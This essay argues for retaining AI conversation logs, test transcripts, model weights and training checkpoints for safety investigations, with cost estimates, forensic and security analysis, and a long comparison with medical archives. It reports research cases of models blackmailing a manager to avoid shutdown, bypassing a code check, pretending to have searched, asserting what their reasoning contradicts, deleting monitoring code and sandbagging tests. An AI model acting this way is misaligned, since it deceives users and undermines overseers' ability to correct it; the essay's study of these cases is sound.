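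The gap between the two columns also raises the question of what to sample. Some harms build up over many conversations, and Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one to the next. If a developer keeps a random 1% of conversations, it will almost always have at most one from a person who had ten before a crisis. Keeping the full histories of 1% of users would solve this, but it would be far more intrusive for the people selected.

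OpenAI has also used stored conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut old conversations at a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and used AI graders to count 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. After each release, they compared the predictions with the model's actual behaviour. In real use, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 4 of every 100,000 replies, and in 322 of every 100,000 it presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise.

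When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 behaviours, though, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming it would fail as often as its predecessor. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product.

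For GPT-5.4, researchers checked about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of failure. They assumed that their search would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they wanted to be 95% sure of finding every kind if there were up to ten. Under these assumptions, the sample was large enough to find failures that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. It was far too small to study a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would have only about a 10% chance of appearing even in a sample of a million.

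A larger sample would not have filled every gap, because the ChatGPT data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Weighting can't correct for a group whose records had no chance of being kept.

Researchers can learn more about the very rarest failures if they have the model's weights. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then reweight the results to estimate how often the unaltered model would. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each prompt in a small set is to cause a failure and extrapolate to much larger sets. A developer that keeps its models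 may therefore need fewer logs. But both methods start from prompts researchers already have, so they can easily miss a failure that depends on a kind of prompt nobody kept.

### What storage would cost

Storing the conversations would be cheap. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* reports that OpenAI's most recently disclosed figure is 2.5 billion messages a day. We can assume that each message, with the reply, the model's written reasoning and some technical details, takes up 10 kilobytes (roughly 1,600 words of plain text), and that storage costs 2 US cents per gigabyte per month. Both numbers are guesses, but storage would still be cheap if either were off by a factor of several.

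| Random share kept | One year of logs | Cost of storing them for a year | Occurrences needed for a 95% chance of one record | For ten records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 9,100 terabytes | $2.2 million | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 910 terabytes | $220,000 | 29 | About 150 |
| 1% | 91 terabytes | $22,000 | About 300 | About 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 9 terabytes | $2,200 | About 3,000 | About 16,000 |

After five years of logging, annual storage would cost five times as much, about $11 million for all the logs or $110,000 for 1% of them. Test transcripts can be much longer, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours. But even if Anthropic's 481 million test transcripts averaged a megabyte each, storing them all would cost only about $115,000 a year at the same price.

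Reading the logs costs much more than storing them. If a small AI model can process a million tokens (word fragments) for 10 cents, processing a year of ChatGPT text once would cost about $230 million, roughly a hundred times as much as storing it for a year. A 1% sample would cost about $2.3 million to read. Risk-weighted sampling doesn't avoid the cost of processing every conversation, because the developer has to run a filter on all of them before deciding which to discard. Developers already run safety filters on much of their traffic, so the extra cost may be modest if those filters can also select the sample.

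Images, audio and agents could change the estimate considerably. To replay a coding agent's work realistically, researchers need the files it was working on as well as the text. Williams and colleagues tested this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, for which they had the complete code. A second AI model simulated the agent's tools, and a third tried to tell the replay from the original. Without extra material, the replay passed for the real session only 11.6% of the time. When the model simulating the tools had the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the third model were guessing. But saving all the files can take a lot of space. xAI's coding assistant uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task in one test, and storing a million tasks of that size would cost about $1.2 million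 a year.

These estimates also leave out security staff, legal work and the harm from a leak. Those burdens, and the privacy of the people in the logs, are much better reasons than the price of disks to keep a small sample.

### How long to keep the records

The best-documented late discovery, involving Anthropic's January test run, took about seven months. One case isn't enough to determine how long records should be kept. The known cases also probably make the delays look shorter than they are, because a failure noticed after the developer has deleted the records may never be documented.

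Old records can also become more useful as the tools for reading them improve. Sheahan found that GPT-5 could do searches that OpenAI's o1, released about a year earlier, was not capable enough to do.

Older conversations are somewhat less useful for predicting what current models will do. Williams and colleagues repeated their replays with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They also found that failure rates often varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. So it makes sense to spread a sample over many weeks, because a sample from a single week, like Anthropic's in December, may not be typical of the year.

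A retention rule could deal with some of this by keeping a smaller share of conversations as they age. A developer might keep everything for 30 days, a random 10% for the rest of the first year and 1% for another four years, with flagged records and confirmed failures on a separate schedule. Under the same assumptions as before, ChatGPT's random collection would level off at about 2,000 terabytes and cost around $470,000 a year. If someone noticed a failure after seven months, researchers would have a 95% chance of finding an example as long as it had happened at least 29 times. After two years, it would need to have happened about 300 times.

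## Why keep old models, and what does it cost and risk?

Even a perfect sample of conversations would show only what a model did the one time each conversation took place. Researchers need the model itself to learn how often it would repeat a behavior, what triggered it, and what happened inside the network. They also need some of its earlier checkpoints to learn when in training the tendency appeared.

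### What researchers learn by rerunning a model

Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 contradicted the obvious reading of the transcript, and researchers had seen this before. In a well-known test, a model learns that it faces shutdown and that the manager responsible is having an affair. Some models blackmail the manager, and their written reasoning can include lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 blackmail transcripts from each of four models and reran the model 100 times from each sentence to see what changed when that sentence was missing. Removing the talk of survival made almost no difference, while sentences in which the model worked out a plan mattered more.

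Macar and colleagues also tried to stop the bad behaviour by inserting doubts or ethical objections into the models' reasoning. Sentences they wrote by hand or copied from other transcripts had little effect, but sentences the model itself produced when rerun from that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour completely. Only the original model can generate those sentences, which is a good reason not to rely on its successor instead.

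The cause of a bad action also determines the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a July 2026 post on investigating such incidents, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the program faster, requiring a person to approve destructive commands may be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it would look for a way around that check. The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its goals, and in 18% without that instruction, which is still a high rate. The examples were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

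Researchers can also vary one condition gradually. In one test, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, had to submit code that an automatic check kept rejecting because of old errors elsewhere. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check without fixing all the errors. It did this less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which suggests that it was avoiding the work. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, interprets Kimi's shortcuts the same way but leaves open whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes.

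A model's own explanation can't replace these experiments. *Why did my model do that* describes a case in which the motive the model cited most often was not the factor that changed its behaviour most in reruns. Anthropic has automated part of this work with a system that picks out unexpected behaviour in stored transcripts, edits the prompts and reruns the model. The system has run thousands of these investigations, and the company uses the results to test tools that read a model's activations. A transcript doesn't contain the activations, but someone with the weights and the full text can closely reproduce them by running the text through the model again.

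### When a tendency appeared

Most public research on intermediate checkpoints uses OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's model family, because the institute publishes many of the checkpoints along with the finished models. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of one OLMo 3 model on the same 76 tasks, with themes such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained power-seeking reasoning.

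After the model had learned to imitate good answers, 25% of its responses showed this behavior. The figure rose to 38% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, peaked at 46% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% in the finished model. A researcher who compared only the 25% and the 12% would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in between. The exact peak is uncertain because the sample of 76 tasks gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point. The later decline is more convincing because it continues across several checkpoints.

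An earlier version of a model can be safer than the finished one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints. On one standard test, the raw model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. For the ordinary chat version, the rate fell to 3.0% after the imitation stage of training and was 3.9% at the end of training. On another test, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%, so later training undid some of the improvement.

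Checkpoints can also show how to prevent a problem. A model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts to express violent or power-hungry views on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found this consistently in two of 12 open models and saved about eight checkpoints from each short training run. In the seven runs where the problem appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task beforehand, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping early. They also reproduced the problem in GPT-4o, but couldn't look for when it began because they had no access to the model's intermediate checkpoints.

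Researchers can see changes inside the network in the same way. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. According to *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of one such probe on the smaller OLMo 3 model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released base model. A monitoring tool that works on a finished model may therefore be much less reliable on an early checkpoint.

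### What a faithful rerun needs

A model's behaviour depends on its instructions as well as its weights. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The resulting model behaved almost perfectly in standard tests. With background instructions about coding, the same checkpoint gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still in only 0.41% of cases. An investigator who reran it without those instructions would probably have cleared it.

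A rerun also needs the documents the model retrieved, the tools it could use and what they returned, and the sampling settings, which control how random its word choices are. Many services route requests among several models, so the investigator needs to know which one answered. Filters can also change the prompt before it reaches the model. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) notes that the image generators in DALL-E and Gemini at one time added words to users' requests to make the people in the pictures more diverse. A record of only the original request would not have included the text the model received.

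*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence by how quickly it disappears. It adapts the idea from computer forensics, where investigators copy a machine's memory before its disks because the memory is lost when the power goes off.

| Evidence, from shortest-lived to longest-lived | Can investigators get it later? |
|---|---|
| Activations and other working data on the AI chips | Rarely, unless the operator set up recording beforehand |
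| The full text given to the model, with background instructions and retrieved documents | Only if the operator logged or intercepted it |
| Messages travelling to and from tools | Only if someone was recording the network traffic |
| The server's memory and the state of the agent software | In principle, but the methods are immature |
| Logs of requests and responses | Usually, if logging was on |
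| The document collection that the model searches | Yes, but its contents keep changing |
| The agent's saved memory and record of actions | If the software keeps them |
| Weights and checkpoints | Easily, for whoever holds them |
| Training data and records of how the developer trained the model | Yes, but usually only the developer has them |

This makes keeping the full text more urgent than keeping the weights. There is also good reason to keep the two together, because researchers can use them to recompute most of the activations at the top of the table. The weights last only as long as the developer chooses to keep them.

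How much investigators can prove depends on their access to the model and its records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer has "white-box" access, meaning the weights, training data and training records, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm has "grey-box" access, to logs, prompts and tools but not to the weights, and can show only that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own. A regulator with "black-box" access sees only inputs and outputs, and then learns that the developer has updated the model. It can test a substitute, but its conclusions will be weak. The regulator's problem is plausible, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tried their framework on a collection of real investigations.

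In this case, the regulator lacks proof of which model produced the harm. A developer could supply much of that proof by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights at release, filing it with an outside body and recording it in every log. Anyone who later opened the archive could check that it contained the right file. The fingerprint takes up a few dozen bytes and reveals nothing useful about the model.

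Agents are harder to rerun than chatbots. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, rerunning an agent requires at least the transcript and snapshots of the files it was working on, and even these may not be enough if the agent used live outside services. AISI had to simulate the internet for its replays. Researchers rarely need to reproduce a run word for word, however. To test whether a warning makes a model stop more often, for example, they can compare many reruns with and without it, since small differences from the original conditions will affect both groups.

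### Findings that nobody can check any more

Medical researchers often rely on models that developers have retired or will soon retire. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) counted 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of these uses, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Wolfrath and colleagues themselves used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI is about to retire, to extract the model names.

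Once a model is retired, researchers can no longer check findings that depend on it. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat 18 software studies that had used OpenAI's models. They could run only five and fully reproduced none. In one of the five, the original researchers had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages, but the reruns gave about 46–55%. The original researchers hadn't named the version of GPT-4 they used, so nobody can tell whether the model had changed, the setup differed or the first figure was too high.

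Withdrawn models affected five of the 18 studies. Missing files and incompatible software versions each affected six, so an archive of weights would have removed only one of several obstacles. The studies were academic, and a developer investigating its own model would have better records.

Open models have a partial version of the same problem. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested eight open models through a commercial hosting service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Other researchers can still download open weights, but they would have to rebuild the service around them. A ninth model, from DeepSeek, never returned a result. Sarkar suspects that the study's own software stopped waiting too soon but can't confirm this, because the service no longer offers that model.

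### Which checkpoints to keep

The case for keeping old models is strongest for every version that people have relied on, including each dated release under a shared product name and models that only the developer's staff use. A rule limited to publicly released models would not have covered two of the four models in Anthropic's hacking incidents: an internal research model and an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6.

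Developers should also keep some checkpoints from the course of training, though far fewer than they save to protect against crashes. For example, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of a small OLMo 2 model, one every thousand steps, and 20 spread across 1.4 million steps of a larger OLMo 3 model. All the experiments took about six hours of computing on Apple hardware. Studying a frontier model's checkpoints would take far more computing, but still little compared with training the model.

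Checkpoints should be closer together in the later stages of training, because behaviour can change quickly there. In one run, Schreiber and Goldstein found the first signs of misalignment soon after step 8 of 40. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows misalignment appearing in far fewer steps when a model imitates bad examples than when it learns through reinforcement. A reasonable rule might require 10 checkpoints from the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, and 20 from the later stages, with closer spacing at the start of each. These numbers are a judgement, and a developer could save more checkpoints at first and delete some after a year if nothing had gone wrong.

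### Storing and running

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At the price assumed earlier for conversation logs, 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing one copy costs $480 a year. Developers rarely publish the size of their models, but a model five times as large would cost five times as much to store.

A developer also needs the optimiser state to continue training from a checkpoint exactly as before. This is the running record that the training software uses to calculate how far to adjust each weight. In a common setup it takes another 12 bytes per parameter, including a more precise copy of the weights, bringing the total to 14 terabytes. Researchers don't need it to run the model, but they would need it to repeat Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 that had branched off from one checkpoint. It therefore makes sense to keep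 the optimiser state for a few checkpoints per model.

| For a model with a trillion parameters | Size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Store the released weights | 2 terabytes | $480 |
| Store them with the optimiser state | 14 terabytes | About $3,400 |
| Store 30 training checkpoints, weights only | 60 terabytes | $14,400 |
| Store 30 training checkpoints with the optimiser state | 420 terabytes | About $101,000 |
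| Keep the released model running on 16 chips | – | About $420,000 |

The last row assumes chips with 192 gigabytes of memory at $3 an hour each. Eleven chips would barely hold the weights, and the model also needs working memory, so a realistic minimum is two standard servers with eight chips each. Running one model all year would cost almost 900 times as much as storing it, and running ten would take ten pairs of servers.

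Research doesn't require that. At the same rate, running an archived model for a week would cost about $8,000, and one pair of servers could run every model in the archive in turn. A duty to keep old models available to the public would therefore cost far more than a duty to store them and run them on request.

Keeping the software working may be harder than maintaining the disks. Angermeir and colleagues could not repeat several studies because supporting programs had changed since publication, and an AI company's serving software is much more complicated. The developer should store the complete software with the weights and start the model at least once a year to check that it still works. Otherwise, after a decade, it could have a perfect copy of the weights that nobody can run. The annual test would also take staff time, but there is no good public estimate of how much.

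### The case for deleting a dangerous model

Keeping old models also creates a security risk, because thieves could take the stored weights or an AI could copy them out. In late 2025, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagined in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic had released a "Claude Opus 5" and then discovered that it was extremely good at designing biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. (The real model of that name came later.) He thinks such a surprise is plausible because people keep finding new abilities in models months after release, and because a capable model might deliberately do badly in safety tests. If the danger were severe enough, he argues, Anthropic should delete the weights, so it shouldn't have promised to keep every released model. The essay *Model weight preservation* finds this worry fairly compelling and prefers a promise with safety exceptions.

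Safety training would not protect anyone if a model were stolen. Schreiber and Goldstein made some large models broadly misaligned with only about 40 steps of training on 5,400 examples, and a thief could use similar methods to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Early checkpoints are even riskier because many come from before the safety training. On one test, the OLMo 3 base model gave unsafe answers ten times as often as the finished chat model. The checkpoints that best show where a behaviour came from may therefore need the tightest security.

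A thief would gain little from many retired models, though. Wolfrath and colleagues list GPT-4's retirement date as 23 October 2026, more than three years after its release, and by then anyone could download better models for free. A thief might still learn trade secrets from GPT-4's weights or use them to find attacks that also work on OpenAI's newer models. The danger is greatest for a recent model that is still ahead of everything freely available, or one with an unusual specialised ability, and it usually shrinks as open models catch up.

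A reader commenting on Häggström's essay suggested that researchers could study a dangerous model in a maximum-security facility with no network connection, then permanently delete it on a fixed date. Disconnecting the archive would stop remote attacks and prevent an AI elsewhere from reaching the weights. Encryption would help protect against physical theft, since two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a wallet. But researchers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so every experiment creates an opportunity for theft. They would also have to run the model inside the facility and check whatever leaves.

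The case for a fixed deletion date is less convincing. If open models have caught up by then, deletion prevents little harm. If they haven't, deletion may destroy the only means of understanding a danger that other developers are about to reproduce. A compulsory review every two years would be better than automatic deletion.

Splitting the decryption key reduces the risk from a single corrupt or careless employee. The developer could divide it among five people at different organisations so that any three can unlock the weights and any two learn nothing. If each person has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, the annual risk falls from 2% with a single keyholder to about 1 in 13,000. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a government could pressure several of them at once, and they might all use the same faulty software. Splitting the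 key still makes the weights much more secure in storage, though it doesn't protect them while a machine is running them. Up to two people could also lose their parts without locking researchers out.

These measures make theft from the archive less likely than theft during the model's commercial life, when copies sit on many networked machines, but theft remains possible. If a stolen model could help someone cause a pandemic, even a small annual risk might outweigh anything researchers could learn from it, so a retention rule needs an exception that lets developers delete such models.

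The developer shouldn't decide alone whether a model is too dangerous to keep. The model may be evidence of the developer's negligence, and a company facing lawsuits would have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Before approving deletion, an outside body could require a specific account of the danger, ask why offline storage isn't enough, and preserve the transcripts and test results. It would need people who understand both the science and the security, and it would have to keep some of its reasons secret, which would make bad decisions harder to challenge.

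The developer could address Häggström's concern about speed by switching the model off at once without permission, removing the weights from every connected machine and keeping one encrypted copy offline while the outside body decides. A file on a disconnected drive can't do anything by itself, so a delay of a few weeks adds only the risk of physical theft. To delete a model, the developer also has to delete the copies at cloud companies and in backups, and it can't delete a copy that someone has already stolen.

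Developers should delete a model only if a thief could do great harm with it, however badly it has behaved. A developer alarmed by Mythos 5's behavior might have erased it in July, before anyone could run the experiments that overturned Anthropic's first explanation.

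## What has medicine gained from keeping samples for later study?

The best evidence from stored AI records is only a few months old, so it can't show what an archive is worth after ten or fifty years. Doctors, by contrast, have kept human tissue since the nineteenth century, and researchers have used some of it to answer questions that nobody could have asked when it was stored.

### Frozen blood and multiple sclerosis

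In multiple sclerosis (MS), inflammation damages the insulation around nerve cells, causing symptoms from numbness to paralysis. Doctors had long suspected that the Epstein–Barr virus, best known for causing glandular fever, also causes MS, but the virus is so common that blood from patients could not show whether they were right. *A role for the Epstein–Barr virus in multiple sclerosis aetiology?* (Hrastelj and Robertson, 2022) puts the infection rate at 99.5–100% in people with MS and about 94% in healthy adults.

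The virus may cause MS, but that gap has other possible explanations. MS may make people more likely to catch the virus, or the few adults who avoid infection may have genes that also protect them from MS. Alberto Ascherio, the Harvard epidemiologist behind much of this research, told the Harvard Gazette after an early study of 305 patients that nobody had previously been able to exclude either possibility. Deliberately infecting thousands of healthy people to test this would be unethical, but researchers can learn much of the same from blood taken years before anyone fell ill. It shows who was uninfected while still healthy and whether the infection or the nerve damage came first.

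The US military began storing serum, the liquid part of blood, for the long term in 1985, when it made HIV tests compulsory, according to *Description and Utilization of the United States Department of Defense Serum Repository* (Perdue, Cost and colleagues, 2015). Service members give blood for the test when they join and about every two years afterwards, and the military freezes the leftover serum.

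Bjornevik and colleagues used this store to study more than 10 million people who served between 1993 and 2013 (*Longitudinal analysis reveals high prevalence of Epstein-Barr virus associated with multiple sclerosis*, 2022). Of these, 955 developed multiple sclerosis (MS) during their service, and 801 of those had suitable samples. The researchers tested up to three samples from each patient: the first available, the last before symptoms began, and one in between. They compared the patients with 1,566 people without MS, matched by age, sex, race or ethnicity, branch of service and date of sample. Horwitz, Hayes-Conroy and colleagues give the counts behind this table (*Falling down the biological rabbit hole*, 2022).

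| Epstein–Barr infection | People who developed MS | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Already present in the first sample | 766 | 1,459 |
| Caught between the first and last samples | 34 | 61 |
| Still absent in the last sample | 1 | 46 |
| Total | 801 | 1,566 |

The researchers chose about two comparison people for each patient, so if the virus were unrelated to MS, every row would show a ratio of roughly one to two. Both infected groups are close to that. The group that remained uninfected had one patient and 46 comparison people. Bjornevik and colleagues calculated that the risk of MS rose 32-fold after Epstein–Barr infection. The risk didn't rise after infection with cytomegalovirus, which spreads in a similar way, so a general tendency to catch viruses is unlikely to explain the result. Levels of a protein released by damaged nerve cells rose only after the Epstein–Barr infection,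 so it's unlikely that hidden early MS came first.

The size of the effect is very uncertain because it depends on a single uninfected patient. *The Epstein-Barr virus appears to be an important cause of multiple sclerosis* (2022), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes the paper's estimate of a 26.5-fold risk of multiple sclerosis for people infected by the time of their last sample (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 191.6). Even the low end would make the virus a major risk factor.

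Horwitz and colleagues object that the link is strong only in people infected during their service. They calculate an odds ratio of just 1.6 for people already infected when they joined, where 1 would mean no link. But they compare these people with everyone who joined uninfected, and 34 of the 35 patients in that group caught the virus before they fell ill. The table gives odds ratios of about 24 for people infected before joining and 26 for those infected later when each group is compared with people still uninfected at the last sample. Their suggestion that stress or deployment might also contribute is more useful, and the military has the personnel records to test it.

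Jeffrey Cohen, a virologist quoted in Scientific American's *Epstein-Barr Virus Found to Trigger Multiple Sclerosis*, wanted proof that preventing the infection prevents MS before he would call the virus a cause. A 2026 review, *Epstein–Barr Virus and Multiple Sclerosis*, still treats the military study as the strongest evidence on timing and concludes that the virus is probably necessary for MS but not sufficient.

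A smaller or shorter-lived store would have missed most of this. Only about one service member in 10,000 developed MS, and the researchers could see the change from uninfected to infected in 34 patients. If the military had kept blood from a random tenth of its members, they would probably have had three or four such patients. The typical patient fell ill about seven and a half years after infection, so if the military had discarded blood after five years, the last uninfected sample from at least half of these patients would have been gone before their symptoms began.

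### Tissue from 1918 and from Kinshasa

Scientists identified influenza as a virus only in the 1930s, so nobody had deliberately saved the strain that killed as many as 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. But Army doctors had sent pieces of dead soldiers' lungs to a medical museum. Its successor, the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, still had them in the 1990s in a collection of three million specimens. In *Capturing a Killer Flu Virus* (Scientific American, 2005), researchers at the institute describe testing samples from 78 victims and, after a year of negative results, finding fragments of the virus's genes in two.

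The researchers had so little tissue left that they feared they would never complete the 1918 influenza virus's sequence. Johan Hultin, a retired pathologist who had read about their work, offered to return to an Alaskan village where he had searched for the virus in 1951. With the village council's permission, he took lung tissue from four victims buried in frozen ground, and one sample contained enough genetic material. *1918 Influenza Pandemic and Highly Conserved Viruses with Two Receptor-Binding Variants* reports a similar shortage in hospital tissue from London, where four of 14 patients' samples tested positive but only two had enough material to sequence the gene being studied.

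By 2005 the researchers had reconstructed the whole virus, according to the National Museum of Health and Medicine's *Closing in on a Killer*. They hoped to learn why it had been so deadly, but their work also recreated a dangerous virus, a result that the Army doctors who sent lung tissue to a museum in 1918 could not have foreseen.

For *A near full-length HIV-1 genome from 1966*, researchers screened 1,645 specimens that doctors in Central Africa had taken for ordinary diagnosis between 1958 and 1966, and found HIV in one, from Kinshasa. The oldest known HIV sequences come from two other Kinshasa samples, taken in 1959 and 1960. They match at only 88% of positions. Since HIV accumulates mutations over time, it must have been spreading for decades to become so varied. *Next-Generation Sequencing Reveals Continued Circulation of Rare HIV-1 Subtypes* (2026) cites estimates that the main group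 of HIV strains originated between 1884 and 1924, long before doctors recognised AIDS in the 1980s.

These collections are much better at showing what a virus was like than how common it was. *Historic and Prehistoric Epidemics* points out that museums and pathology departments tend to keep their most interesting specimens, so researchers probably can't reconstruct an epidemic from them.

### What laboratories must keep

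When doctors remove tissue for diagnosis, a laboratory usually embeds it in a block of wax, cuts thin slices from the block and puts them on glass slides. Each slide shows one slice, stained in one way, but the laboratory can cut new slices from the block years later and run tests that didn't exist when the tissue was removed.

*The retention and storage of pathological records and specimens* (Wilkins and Wells, 2025), the professional guidance for UK laboratories, recommends keeping blocks for 30 years and slides cut from them for at least eight. The US federal minimums are longer for these slides than for blocks, at ten years and two respectively (FindLaw, *Standard: Retention requirements*). Keeping blocks longer makes more sense for research, because researchers can answer more questions with a block than with a slide. Some US institutions keep samples for much longer than the minimum.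 The University of Missouri System keeps both blocks and slides for 25 years, and after ten it may release them to its research store if the medical director of the pathology department agrees.

These rules exist mainly for the patient's own care, and they would not have saved the historically important samples. Under a 30-year rule, a laboratory could have thrown away a 1918 lung in 1948, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. UK guidance says laboratories normally discard leftover material once they have checked the test report, so the military's frozen serum also existed only because someone chose to keep it.

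Drug makers have a duty closer to the one regulators might impose on AI developers. US manufacturing rules require them to keep a reserve sample of every batch, generally until a year after its expiry date. The sample must be large enough to repeat most quality tests at least twice. If patients report an unexpected reaction, the company or a regulator can test the sample from the batch they took.

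Laboratories mostly pay for storage from their ordinary budgets. Research biobanks usually depend on grants, their host institutions and fees from researchers, which makes their future less secure. Wilkins and Wells warn UK laboratories to consider the cost and environmental impact of freezers and data servers, and say they should never keep anything just "because we can". They also advise laboratories to record what they discard, how and when, and to keep that record for at least five years.

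An American diagnostic laboratory that closes must arrange for its slides, blocks and records to stay available for the rest of the required period. This rule doesn't cover biobanks that only do research. If one loses its funding, what happens to its samples depends on what the donors agreed to and whether another institution will pay to store them.

### Samples that nobody used

At the end of 2024 the military store held 78.6 million samples, and its staff believe it is the largest serum bank in the world. Mabila, Russell and colleagues (2026) found in *A New Era of Research* that it had filled 164 requests for serum in the 12 years from 2013, and they identified 112 published studies, about nine a year. Even the MS study needed at most about 7,100 samples, roughly one in 9,000 of those available to researchers.

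The other samples were still worth keeping, since nobody could have known in 1993 which few dozen recruits would matter. But some of the underuse was avoidable. About 17 million samples, more than a fifth, were unavailable to researchers, many because they lacked identifying or demographic information or had errors in their records. The military didn't fully inventory the samples or link them to health and service records until 1994, nine years after it began long-term storage. Access is also narrow. *Humoral Immunity to Primary Smallpox Vaccination* describes the store as open to Defense Department investigators for research relevant to the military.

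The donors aren't typical of the country either. Men make up 77.9% of them, and people under 30 gave 68.6% of the samples, while those over 50 gave 1.7%. This skew did little harm to the MS study because it compared soldiers with similar soldiers, but the same samples would give a poor estimate of how common a disease is among older women.

### How old models differ from old tissue

Biobanks have to ration tissue because it runs out, but a developer can copy model weights as often as it likes. The military also needed blood from millions of people because each body is different. A developer needs only one stored file for each model version that mattered, since that file can represent every copy of the version.

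Researchers can also run experiments on a model that they could never run on a person. Ascherio could not infect half of a group of recruits and compare them with the rest, but an AI developer can take two copies of a checkpoint, add the suspected cause to one copy's training, and compare the two. Anthropic did something similar with the two versions of Mythos 5. If the weights are kept, researchers can turn a retrospective study into a controlled experiment, which gives much stronger evidence of cause than frozen blood samples can.

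An AI model is like a block because it can produce new evidence, while a transcript, like a slide, records only one occasion. Medical researchers face the same limit when they work from old test results. Rodomonti, Pache and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective In Silico Analysis of Routine Laboratory Data*, searched routine laboratory records from 10,669 people with MS and 42,222 people with other diseases for a link to the Epstein–Barr virus. Searching records takes far less work than thawing blood, but it can include only patients whose doctors had ordered the relevant test. A rule for AI should follow the British order and make developers keep weights for at least as long as most transcripts.

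The comparison with medicine is weakest on whose interests the archive serves. A patient usually benefits if the hospital keeps the tissue block, because doctors may need it again to choose a treatment. An AI developer's archive is partly evidence of faults in its own product, so the company may be better off without it. Drug makers are in much the same position, so their reserve samples are a better precedent than a voluntary biobank. The duty on closing laboratories should also apply to AI developers, who would have to name a custodian for their model weights before they run into financial trouble.

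Speed also matters more for AI. The MS study appeared 37 years after the military began storing serum. A fault in a popular model can reach millions of people on the day of release, and the developer may repeat it in a successor within months. If researchers had to wait a year for records from an archive, the records might still help historians but would do little for current users.

### How conversations differ from blood

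The most important lesson for logs is to keep ordinary ones. If the military had stored blood only from people who were already ill, Bjornevik and colleagues could not have shown that Epstein-Barr infection came before multiple sclerosis. A developer that keeps only the conversations its filters flag will have the same gap in its records. Test transcripts from before anyone suspected a problem are valuable for the same reason.

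Poor labels would make an AI archive unusable, as they did part of the serum store. Developers can automatically record details such as the model version when a chat takes place, but may be unable to reconstruct them later. The archive may also be unrepresentative, because people who let a company keep their chats may differ from people who refuse, much as the soldiers who gave serum differ from everyone else.

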